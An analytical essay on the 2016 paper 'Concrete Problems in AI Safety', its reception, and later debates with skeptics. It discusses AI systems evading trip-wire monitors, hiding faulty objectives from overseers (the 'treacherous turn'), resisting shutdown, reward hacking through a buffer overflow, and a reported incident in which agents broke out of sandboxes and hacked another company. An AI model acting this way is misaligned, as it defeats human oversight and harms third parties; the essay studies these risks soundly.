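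### What the paper left out and what it kept

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains no argument for an intelligence explosion, no date for human-level AI and no estimate of the chance of extinction. It cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky as members of a "futurist community" and says that accidents can be discussed without invoking the extreme scenario of superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. In its conclusion, the paper calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and says that the risk of larger ones is "more difficult to gauge".

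Amodei did not rule out these scenarios. He told Baum that if an extremely powerful system had the problems in the paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He preferred problems he could test, and called this difference from people who worried about such systems "tactical".

Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from MIRI, surveyed eight areas, organized around what happens as learning systems become more intelligent and autonomous. Like "Concrete Problems," it called for better objectives and for systems whose actions a human overseer could assess. But it made a separate topic of how to keep a system safe when its objective does not match its designers' intentions, while "Concrete Problems" deals with this mostly in scattered suggestions.

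Several of those suggestions come close to Bostrom's argument. On wireheading, Amodei and colleagues are particularly concerned about systems that get their reward from people, because such a system has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". Elsewhere, they mention research on keeping an agent from blocking people who try to shut it down, and call this an interesting problem in its own right.

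"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes "trip wires", in which developers deliberately leave a few flaws that a well-behaved system would never exploit, monitor them, and stop any system that uses one. It warns that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm, which would be a small version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

A system's ability to recognize trip wires also affects what people can learn from a test. Suppose that 20 out of 100 systems would exploit a flaw in their reward. If a trip wire catches 18 of them, only 2 of the 82 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 2 percent. If the dangerous systems are good at recognizing trip wires and only 2 get caught, 18 of the 98 that pass are dangerous, or about 18 percent. The designers have then learned almost nothing, since 20 percent of the systems were dangerous to begin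 with. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses this possibility in one sentence and proposes no experiment on it.

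## Which objections the paper answered

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't claim that superintelligence is possible, so someone who thinks it is impossible could agree with everything in the paper. A skeptic's approval therefore doesn't show that the paper answered their objection.

Amodei and colleagues answered an objection if they showed that it was false or that it made no difference to the conclusion it attacked. They sidestepped it if people could take up the proposed research without giving up the objection. For example, a farmer wants a fence to keep out wolves, and a neighbor objects that there are no wolves in the valley. The farmer would answer the objection by showing the neighbor wolf tracks. The farmer would sidestep it by saying that the fence will also keep the sheep from straying, since the neighbor might then help build it while still believing there are no wolves.

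| Objection | Deciding passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worry is too vague to work on | "ready for experimentation today" | Answered | Each problem comes with a proposed experiment |
| It is too distant | "both short- and long-term" | Answered for existing systems only | For distant systems, the methods must still work on them |
| Machines will not become conscious or evil | "not a bug, but simply how the environment works" | Answered | None of the five failures requires either |
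| Bad objectives are only designers' mistakes | "emerging from general causes" | Mostly answered | Careful designers face the same obstacles, but may still fix errors as they appear |
| Superintelligence is impossible or limited | "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" | Sidestepped | The five problems arise in weak systems too |
| A capable AI would understand ethics | "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data" | Partly answered | Knowledge does not correct a wrong objective, but a designer might build the knowledge into the objective |
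| An off switch is enough | "an interesting problem in its own right" | Mostly sidestepped | The paper has no experiment on machines that resist shutdown |
| Alarm harms the field | "a justified loss of trust in automated systems" | Sidestepped | Accidents harm the field too, but warnings might still do so |

Russell, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, sorted the reactions of technical audiences into three kinds. Some people deny that there is a problem, some accept it but argue against working on it, and some propose an instant solution. Amodei and colleagues answered the second group best, because they gave researchers specific problems to work on.

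### Vagueness and malice

Amodei told Baum that much of the doubt among critics like Etzioni came from vagueness: "how do you work on this?" The pole-on-a-cart experiment answers that question well because it specifies a task, the share of attempts on which the program sees its reward, and what would count as success.

The earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* partly agreed with the objection, conceding that most of the necessary work is "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs for smarter-than-human systems. MIRI responded by looking for general theory that might apply to almost any advanced system, while Amodei and colleagues started from existing systems.

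"Concrete Problems" answers the complaint about vagueness unevenly. It reviews a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but describes its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary. The paper is therefore least precise about the two problems closest to Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals, where the complaint was most justified.

"Concrete Problems" answered the objection about malice more completely. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2017) recorded Amodei's impression that machine-learning researchers largely associated AI safety with machines that "malevolently rise up and attack their creators". Even those who knew better worried that discussing safety would feed that fear. Amodei called this "a silly state of affairs".

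"Concrete Problems" gives the example of a program that discovers a buffer overflow in the code that calculates its reward. A buffer overflow is a common programming error that lets data spill into the wrong part of a computer's memory, and the program can use it to give itself an enormous score. A system that only seeks reward would treat this like any other way of getting it, without needing any feelings about its designers. Russell and Bostrom had already argued that the risk didn't depend on malice, but Amodei and colleagues gave programmers an example they could recognize from their own work.

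Etzioni's better version of the objection was that intelligence does not give a machine a will of its own. The paper also contains a practical reply to this. Developers were already giving systems direct control over equipment instead of only asking them for recommendations, so a machine would not have to acquire autonomy by itself.

### Designers' mistakes

LeCun thought a disaster would require many stupid engineering mistakes. Amodei and colleagues considered a similar view, that bad objectives "reflect failures in competence by individual designers", and replied that general causes make a good objective hard to write.

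If objectives fail because their designers are incompetent, a better designer should solve the problem, whereas if the cause is general, competent people in unrelated fields should keep running into it. "Concrete Problems" gives examples from evolved circuits, online advertising and video games, which favors the general explanation. The examples show that the problem occurs in different fields, but not how common it is, because the paper does not count how many objectives work as intended.

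Amodei and colleagues also conceded that in relatively simple systems, designers can often correct these problems by trial and error "without too much harm." This is compatible with LeCun's more considered argument that engineers will make AI reliable the way they made airplanes reliable. Amodei and colleagues had reasons to expect trial and error to work less well on systems that act over long periods, but they had no such systems to test.

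### Ethics and off switches

Amodei and colleagues cited Davis's review but did not discuss its argument that it would be easy to make a machine moral if it could understand morality. They came closest to answering it when they remarked that a wrong objective produces harm even if the system learns perfectly. This is similar to Bensinger's point that understanding morality is different from following it.

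Davis could answer that the designer should put the machine's understanding into its objective, and "Concrete Problems" suggests some ways to do this. One is to leave a robot uncertain about its reward but have it assume that a random change to its surroundings is more likely to be bad than good, which is reasonable because people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves. A learned objective would still be open to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues showed that a machine's understanding is not enough by itself, but they did not show that putting it into the objective is hard.

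An off switch can fail because nobody uses it in time or because the machine prevents its use. "Concrete Problems" addresses the first possibility by noting that machines that control industrial processes can do harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee". In the interview with Wiblin, Amodei imagined a system that mismanages the stock market and does damage that takes a long time to undo, so turning it off would stop the trading but would not restore people's savings.

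Davis's critics were more worried about a machine that resists being turned off. "Concrete Problems" mentions this in a parenthesis and cites two studies of it, but none of its five problems is about shutdown. It gave readers who already believed in Davis's grenade no reason to change their minds.

### Limits and alarm

Amodei and colleagues avoided the question of whether superintelligence is possible, and Amodei was unsure. He told Wiblin that he preferred to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, because nobody knew whether a machine would "rocket past human level". Amodei, who had trained in biophysics, could imagine a hundred thousand copies of a human-level program transforming biology within days, but he could also imagine slow experiments and increasingly difficult problems holding them back. He guessed that progress would be fast, but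 added, "I don't really think anyone knows what they're talking about on this question."

In "Concrete Problems", Amodei and colleagues partly agreed with critics who thought alarm about AI was harmful, complaining that extreme scenarios can make discussion "unnecessarily speculative". They also pointed out that small accidents could make the public lose trust in the field. A researcher who feared a backlash therefore had a selfish reason to support safety work, but could still believe that Musk's talk of demons was doing damage.

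Wiblin asked Amodei whether people were overstating the risk and might delay something very useful. Amodei replied that he was not trying to slow AI down, and compared safety work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. The comparison is a good defense of research but a weaker one of public warnings, because Bengio and Etzioni were complaining about false alarms.

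### "Robustly useful"

The most important claim in the paper is that its research is "likely to be robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks". The value of a piece of safety research can be written roughly as

V = N + ptB

where N is its value for existing systems and p is the probability that very capable AI will arrive and be dangerous without such research. If that happens, t is the probability that the method still works, and B is how much good it would then do.

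The White House's advisers reasoned about policy in a similar way. If the near-term benefits alone justify the work, nobody has to settle how likely the long-term risk is, and a person who expects human-level AI in 2040 can work on the same project as a person who expects it in 2400. This was an advance on the public argument, in which people kept returning to dates that nobody could know.

But a project can be worth doing without being the best one available. Suppose that two projects each cost 10 units, and that B is 1,000 for both. The first teaches speech recognizers to report their own uncertainty, with N = 12 and t = 0.1. The second is about keeping very capable systems from resisting shutdown, with N = 0 and t = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on one project and still have different priorities:

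| | Speech recognizers | Resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic (p = 0.001) | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Worried researcher (p = 0.1) | 12 + 10 = 22 | 50 |

Both would pay for the first project. The worried researcher would much prefer the second, which the skeptic considers a waste of money.

If safety research is useful now, companies might also be expected to pay for it without encouragement. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of another interview, raises this point. Amodei answered that such research has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so people tend to invest too little in it. In terms of the formula, a company may count N and ignore ptB. This is plausible, but the case for doing more than companies would do anyway then depends on the disputed terms.

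People could agree to start safety work without agreeing on when human-level AI would arrive, but they needed a date to decide how much to do and how urgently. Amodei thought that researchers had far more experience building systems that predict and act than giving those systems complex goals. If human-level AI took a long time to arrive, work on goals might catch up. If it required only larger versions of existing systems, there might be too little time, and he considered the risk much higher in that case.

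### Whether the methods carry over

The value of the research proposed in "Concrete Problems" for reducing extreme risk depends on how likely safety methods developed on today's systems are to work on far more capable ones. Amodei and colleagues expected the "fundamental challenges" they described to become more important as AI improved, but they did not argue at length that solutions would carry over.

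Amodei defended the assumption in his interview with Wiblin. He classified problems by what goes wrong rather than by how powerful the system is, so a household robot and a superhuman machine can both have the wrong objective. He compared this to reinforcement learning, which applies to a program crossing a simple grid as well as to one that plays Go. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 workshop talk by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI, similarly assumed that future AI systems "might be substantially similar" to existing ones.

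Amodei wanted researchers to update their methods as systems improved, and did not expect a method from 2016 to work unchanged on a superintelligence. This makes it much easier to believe that early safety work would help with later systems. If, for example, each new generation of systems has a 10 percent chance of defeating an existing method, the method has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of surviving ten generations. If researchers notice and repair nine out of ten failures before they do serious harm, the chance of getting safely through each generation rises to 99 percent, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to about 90 percent.

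This depends on researchers noticing the failures. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a system understands its programmers well enough, it has a reason to hide a faulty objective from them, much as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Weak systems cannot do this, so testing them would give no practice in catching it. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* also warns that AI safety could be an unusually difficult science, because dangerous systems may look safer than they are.

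More capable systems are better at finding loopholes. Taylor and colleagues rejected any long-term solution that depends on a system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of a certain strategy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested one method that fails this test, "adversarial blinding", in which designers would train a system so that it could not understand how they calculate its reward. This might work well on a program that plays video games, but a system that can do scientific research might work out the missing information from everything else it knows.

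Amodei told Wiblin that a few of his own colleagues responded to the safety team's papers by saying, "that's machine learning work, I don't actually see how it connects to AGI". He granted that they might be right, and that the final systems might be too different for the work to matter. He said he would be "pretty happy" even then, because the research would still have been useful machine learning. That is a good reason for a machine-learning researcher to take the chance, but it would do little to reassure someone who was relying on the research to prevent a catastrophe.

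Safety researchers have continued to disagree about how much to rely on experiments with existing systems. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, an online discussion, includes the argument that the most valuable research depends more on detailed reasoning about how methods will scale than on solving early versions of the problems in existing systems. One participant replied that the most valuable research was more likely to come from trying to align models that already exceed people at narrow tasks. Amodei preferred experiments because he thought long chains of reasoning could easily lose touch with reality. He also recognized that short-term work may not generalize, so he looked for problems that were general in concept but that he could test immediately.

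The transfer assumption is more believable for some of the five problems than for others. A speech recognizer isn't trained to hide that an accent is unfamiliar, so a method for detecting unfamiliar data might carry over quite well. Methods against reward hacking have to work on a system that is searching for ways around them, and more capable systems are better at that search.

### What MIRI thought was missing

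MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in July 2016, about a month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI wrote that the new agenda would take up about half of its research time. According to the announcement, Amodei and colleagues began with the long-term problems that were easiest to connect to existing systems, whereas MIRI's older agenda began with the ones people understood least, because those might require the most work. The new agenda was between these two approaches.

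Four of its eight topics resemble problems in the Google paper. MIRI also wanted systems to notice when their training data left the right answer unclear, to help people assess their work, to pursue goals in the world rather than in their own sensor readings, and to avoid large side effects. The other four topics have no close counterpart among the five problems:

- imitating a person who is doing a difficult task;
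- forming cautious concepts, so that a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty does not decide that the cat might count as food;
- "mild optimization", or achieving a goal well enough without trying as hard as possible;
- removing a system's incentives to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

Mild optimization is harder to specify than it sounds. A designer could tell a machine to accept any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of making 1,234,567 paperclips. But the first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

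Jessica Taylor had proposed a better rule, called quantilization. The machine ranks its possible actions by how likely they are to succeed and chooses at random from the top 1 percent. If a random action from the whole set does unforeseen harm h on average, a random action from the top 1 percent does at most 100h on average, even if all the harm comes from actions in that group. There is no such limit on the harm from a machine that always picks the highest-ranked action, because that action might be the most harmful of all. The difficulty is finding a set of actions in which a random choice from the top 1 percent is both safe and good enough to do the job.

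Removing bad incentives is harder still, because rewarding a machine for shutting down when people want it to gives it a reason to make them want that. Taylor and colleagues wanted a machine with no incentive to cause or prevent a change of objective, a reason to preserve people's ability to make the change, and accurate beliefs about how its actions affect whether the objective changes. They knew of no design that met all three conditions. A machine that is unsure what people want might defer to them, but it could stop once it became confident, even if it was wrong. For example, if it concluded that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might try to give opiates to as many of them as possible.

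Amodei accepted that the list of five problems was incomplete. He told Wiblin that there were "almost certainly things that are very specific to powerful systems", but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. He thought researchers should work first on the problems they could identify, and that some of the rest might have to wait until very late. Waiting is reasonable if early versions of those problems appear in time, but it is risky for deception because the first clear example might come from a system that is already hard to control.

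His preference for testable problems also does not explain every omission. Taylor and colleagues proposed testing mild optimization in games much like the Atari ones. Researchers would add glitches that a clever sequence of moves could exploit, then look for methods that score well without using them. This test is as concrete as the room full of vases in *Concrete Problems*. Shutdown and deception were probably harder to study with the systems of 2016. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) later described the danger of deceptive behavior and unwanted goals in terms of how developers train modern systems, so the more extreme worries did not have to remain outside machine learning.

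### Accidents in the real world

Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, made a very different criticism. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. They argued that the original paper concentrates on a developer's control over a system and neglects the organizations and people around it.

Their best cases are two fatal car crashes, which they discuss under safe exploration because companies were using public roads to gather data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. A human operator was supposed to intervene but was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review operators' behavior afterward but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates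 such crashes, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

A May 2016 Tesla crash in Florida is a better reply to the off-switch objection than anything in "Concrete Problems." The car was on Autopilot and hit a truck after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver had a working off switch and could have taken over at any moment, but did nothing. Investigators cited overreliance on automation, and found that Tesla's method of checking the driver's attention through the steering wheel was ineffective.

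In the paper's defense, both cars first made a mistake of perception, and a car able to recognize an unfamiliar situation might have slowed down. But better software does not always mean fewer crashes, because drivers may pay less attention as it improves. Suppose a car misses an obstacle once in 100,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 such errors, leaving one crash every 10 million miles. If engineers make the software ten times better but the driver relaxes and catches only half the errors, there will be one crash every 2 million miles. That is five times as many crashes, although a test of the software alone would show a large improvement.

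Another case shows a limit in the paper's definition of an accident. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of private information. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may knowingly build a system that benefits the company and harms other people. The 2016 definition assumes a designer with good intentions, so it does not cover harm that the designer was willing to accept. Amodei and colleagues did mention harm to other people's interests, but as something for the machine to learn to avoid.

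The third case is weaker. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe say the program shut down because Watson could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer in 2018, but the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017, so the drug cannot have been the cause. The case still illustrates how a convenient substitute for the right data can make a system useless to doctors.

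Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators "hardly ever" attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. They chose only a few cases, so they cannot show how often this is true. Their argument does expose a second kind of transfer that "Concrete Problems" takes for granted. A safety method has to carry over from weak systems to strong ones, and also from a laboratory to a company with deadlines and distracted staff.

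Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the 2016 authors, later took up part of this concern. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which they co-wrote, added monitoring systems and reducing hazards in deployment to a new list of research problems. Dobbe was not satisfied with the field's progress and made the same complaint about the *International AI Safety Report* in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

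### Concession or method

Amodei called his difference with people who studied extreme risk "tactical". He may have meant that he left out superintelligence because he thought testable problems were the best way to make progress, or because he thought mentioning it would lose his audience.

He explained the first reason to Wiblin at length. When a subject lies in the future, he said, the standard technique is to find a "short term bridge", something conceptually similar that researchers can test immediately. He had also been unhappy with how safety researchers talked about utility functions and incentives in the abstract, because he thought it hid many assumptions. Steinhardt was using the same approach years later, when he set out in his talk *Aligning Massive Models* to connect the failures of current systems to those that people fear in future ones. People who had adopted the approach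 only to win over skeptics would have had less reason to keep it once the subject was respectable.

But the audience mattered too. Amodei wanted research that did not prey on fears of malevolent machines, and thought safety researchers should not mention AGI in "every other word". Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 list, was more open about persuasion. In a comment published in the Alignment Newsletter, he said he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" rather than with philosophical arguments.

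The omission was therefore mainly a choice of method, one that conveniently suited skeptical readers, and not a concession that the extreme case was unfounded. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought catastrophe was the default outcome, and that it was perhaps more likely than not that the way to make AI safe would become clear as human-level AI approached. But he saw no reason in principle why an AI could not destroy humanity, and he thought people should take the possibility seriously. Researchers who read only *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would not have learned that its lead author believed this.

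## How researchers reacted, and who changed their minds

People on both sides of the argument about superintelligence praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when it appeared.

### The first reactions

*MIT Technology Review* reported on the paper the day it appeared. Its writer contrasted the fashionable worry about superhuman machines with "the simple robots and glitchy virtual assistants of today", and presented Google as seeking a middle way. Etzioni, who had complained that talk of AI's dangers was too vague for scientists and engineers to engage with, found Google's scenarios specific enough for real research. "It's the right people asking the right questions," he said, though he thought it unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice.

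In the interview that Conn published ten weeks later, Amodei told Baum that the response was more positive than he had expected. He remembered headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", and thought reporters had understood that he and his co-authors were engineers working out what could go wrong, not people warning about killer robots. He quoted Etzioni's remark about the right questions but omitted his remark about the answers.

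Organizations that worried about long-term risk were just as pleased. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a "milestone". She thought the problems it listed mattered for both near-term and long-term safety, and that the list was probably incomplete. MIRI called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about the risks of advanced AI, recommended the paper as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund.

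Open Philanthropy also disclosed that four of the six authors were its "friends and technical advisors", so its praise is less independent than a reviewer's would be. The Future of Life Institute was not independent either, because it was funding Christiano's work. MIRI's welcome is more informative, because its researchers preferred to work on different problems, which they set out in their own agenda a month later.

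Baum asked whether anyone had objected that researchers should just make AI more capable and not worry about safety. "Maybe such people do exist, but I haven't met any," Amodei said. They did exist, since 12 percent of machine-learning researchers in the survey that Grace and colleagues ran that summer wanted society to give safety research a lower priority. But they may not have told Amodei, the paper's lead author. If 12 of 100 colleagues held that view, and each had a one-in-ten chance of telling him, the chance that none would is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent.

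### Approving the research, rejecting the risk

In September 2016, three months after he praised "Concrete Problems", Etzioni published his survey article under the headline that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. This did not contradict his praise, since accepting the paper's arguments did not require believing in superintelligence.

Amodei had largely attributed the doubts of critics like Etzioni to vagueness. If he was right, removing the vagueness should have reduced their doubts. Etzioni came to think the research worth doing, but he still placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He had apparently objected to working on the problem because it was vague, and he had other reasons for not fearing superintelligence. His approval in June therefore did not show whether he would support work that only makes sense if the danger is real, such as research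 on machines that resist shutdown.

Etzioni seems to have missed even the paper's good answer to the point about malice. In the opening lines of an article he wrote some years later, he attributes to Bostrom and to Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the view that "malevolent superintelligence is an existential risk for humanity". *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on LessWrong, reprints the article.

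Etzioni's new proposal was to watch for "canaries", advances that would warn people that human-level AI was getting close, as a canary's collapse once warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that canaries help only if there is ample time between the warning and the arrival of dangerous machines. It also addresses Etzioni's comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth betting on. The comparison fails if the probability of disaster is more than tiny, and Etzioni should then be worried by his own reasoning. He and his critics therefore disagreed about how likely disaster was and how much time a warning would leave, which Amodei and colleagues had deliberately not estimated.

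### Which arguments persuade

Four months after the paper appeared, Scott Alexander tested whether essays could change people's minds about AI risk. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) describes how he asked some 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, which he assigned by the last digit of their birth dates. Four made the case for worrying about superintelligence, and the fifth was a control about whether people live in a computer simulation. His main measure, chosen in advance, was readers' overall concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the readers also answered the questions before reading.

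On average, concern rose by half a point. The difference between the four essays and the control was statistically significant, but the differences among the four were not. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Readers also rated how likely they thought each step of the argument was:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
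| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligence turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The readers most doubted the early date and the sudden takeoff, which were also the claims that public skeptics criticized most. Alexander pointed out that the argument does not strictly depend on either.

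His readers were unusual in that sixty percent already knew the debate at least fairly well, and presumably most of them liked his writing. One commenter suggested that some had agreed out of politeness. The control essay made no case about AI, so it could not rule this out. Another commenter counted 3,627 people in the first round and 2,347 in the second, so more than a third did not return. Since all four essays argued directly for the extreme danger, the experiment could not show whether a more practical text would have done better.

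Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS (the later name of NIPS) or ICML. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point in the interview. Specialists in reinforcement learning accepted it more often than those in computer vision or language. The groups were small, but the difference fits the experience of Amodei, who became more worried when he moved from speech recognition to reinforcement learning.

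Five or six months later, 51 percent of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. Conversation may well work better than an essay, because an interviewer can answer a researcher's particular objection. But Gates had no control group and relied on the researchers' own reports. Field later found no significant effect when researchers read a short passage by Russell and others.

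Gates and Burns (2022), *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, is the closest thing to a test of the 2016 approach. They asked roughly 28 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. Three of the eight were by people who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

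| Overall place | Author and text | Co-author of the 2016 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | Yes |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | No |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | No |
| 4–5 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Yes |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | No |
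| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Yes |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | No |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | No |

The researchers preferred technical texts by people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, appeals to fear and a focus on existential risk, and they asked for empirical evidence. Amodei and colleagues had written for readers like these. The texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith came last, though Gates and Burns noted that people already worried about AI tended to like them.

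The study cannot show which feature made some texts more popular, because the popular ones were more technical, came from machine-learning researchers and mostly had less to do with extinction. Everyone also read the texts in the same order, so an early one could have affected the ratings of a later one. The more serious limitation is that a reader can enjoy a text without changing their mind. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk, which makes them easy to agree with, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before.

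Gates's own talk is a partial counterexample, because it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. It discussed a survey of researchers much like the audience, so it could address objections they actually had. A frank text can therefore be popular, but nobody has shown that concrete texts change more minds about the danger than frank ones do. Testing this would require randomly assigning researchers to read one kind or the other, then asking them a year later what they believed and what they were working on.

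### How far the research spread

Amodei told Baum that the share of researchers working on safety had been too low a year earlier but was rising toward a healthier level. Since he joined OpenAI, newcomers and established researchers had been telling him they wanted to work on safety.

Gates's interviews give a rough measure of how far this had gone six years later. Seventy-six percent of the 97 researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 (24 percent) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to raise the question with people who had already rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 could be as low as 13 percent. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more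 specific research question or some incentive. Some who were not interested said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered examples and research questions in 2016. Yet at the end of 2022, Gates and Burns recommended "more collections of problems" that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. Evidently, either the paper had not reached everyone it was meant for, or its list had become outdated as the field's main focus shifted from game-playing agents to language models.

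*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was the most direct attempt at a new list. It groups its problems under four aims: making systems withstand unusual conditions, detecting hazards, steering systems toward the intended goals, and reducing dangers in the systems' surroundings. Of the problems on the 2016 list, distributional shift falls mainly under the first two aims and reward hacking under the third. The fourth aim has no counterpart on that list.

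The growing support for safety research in the surveys is better evidence of goodwill than of effort, because respondents can say society should do more without doing any of the research themselves.

The concern has also entered the law. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents alongside unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that make copies of themselves. The paragraph is a recital, which explains a law's purpose but does not impose duties by itself. It is not possible to say how much of this is due to a research paper and how much to the systems that companies released in the meantime.

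### The skeptics ten years later

Ng still rejects the danger. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin. He gave his reasons at greater length in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023. He had spoken to many of the leading people who feared extinction, he wrote, and "I just don't get it". To show how one might estimate the risk, he broke a hypothetical AI takeover in the next hundred years into three steps:

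1. One of the world's best AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

These multiply to 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

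The method is useful because it shows critics exactly where they disagree. The second probability must be the chance that other systems fail to act given that the first has gone wrong, and the two events may have a common cause. If companies train their systems in similar ways, or use copies of one model to monitor each other, whatever corrupted the first system could corrupt the rest. Raising the second probability to one in two makes the total 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher but still small. To reach 5 percent, the median probability that surveyed researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome, someone would have to put all three steps at about 37 percent. Ng and the typical respondent would therefore disagree about far more than one step. Ng expected this disagreement and attributed it to people's tendency to overestimate the chance of rare disasters they can picture vividly.

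Ng's first step is the easiest to check against experience. He justified the low figure partly by claiming that existing systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm, a claim much like Davis's argument about ethics. The simulated attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues found are far from an attempt to wipe out humanity, but they weaken Ng's reason for his number.

Ng's argument has changed more than his conclusion. His Mars comparison relied on the risk being distant, but he did not rely on that in 2023, when he asked Congress to fund government agencies to study "concrete AI risk scenarios," including takeover, and estimate the probability of each. He had come to think that useful work was possible, and he hoped it would separate the realistic worries from the rest.

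LeCun has changed his mind less. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He is also untroubled by a recent series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

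This explanation is close to the 2016 paper's definition of an accident. An agent that breaks into another company while doing exactly what someone asked is a good example of an incomplete objective. The explanation also weakens LeCun's 2016 reassurance that a disaster would take many stupid engineering mistakes, because by his account one of the world's leading AI companies had just made some.

LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". Each one may be, but preventing all of them is much harder. If companies run 500 risky tests and each has a 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. A leak matters little as long as it results only in a hacked company and a public apology. Whether one could ever cause irreversible harm depends on how capable the systems become, and LeCun has not changed his view on that.

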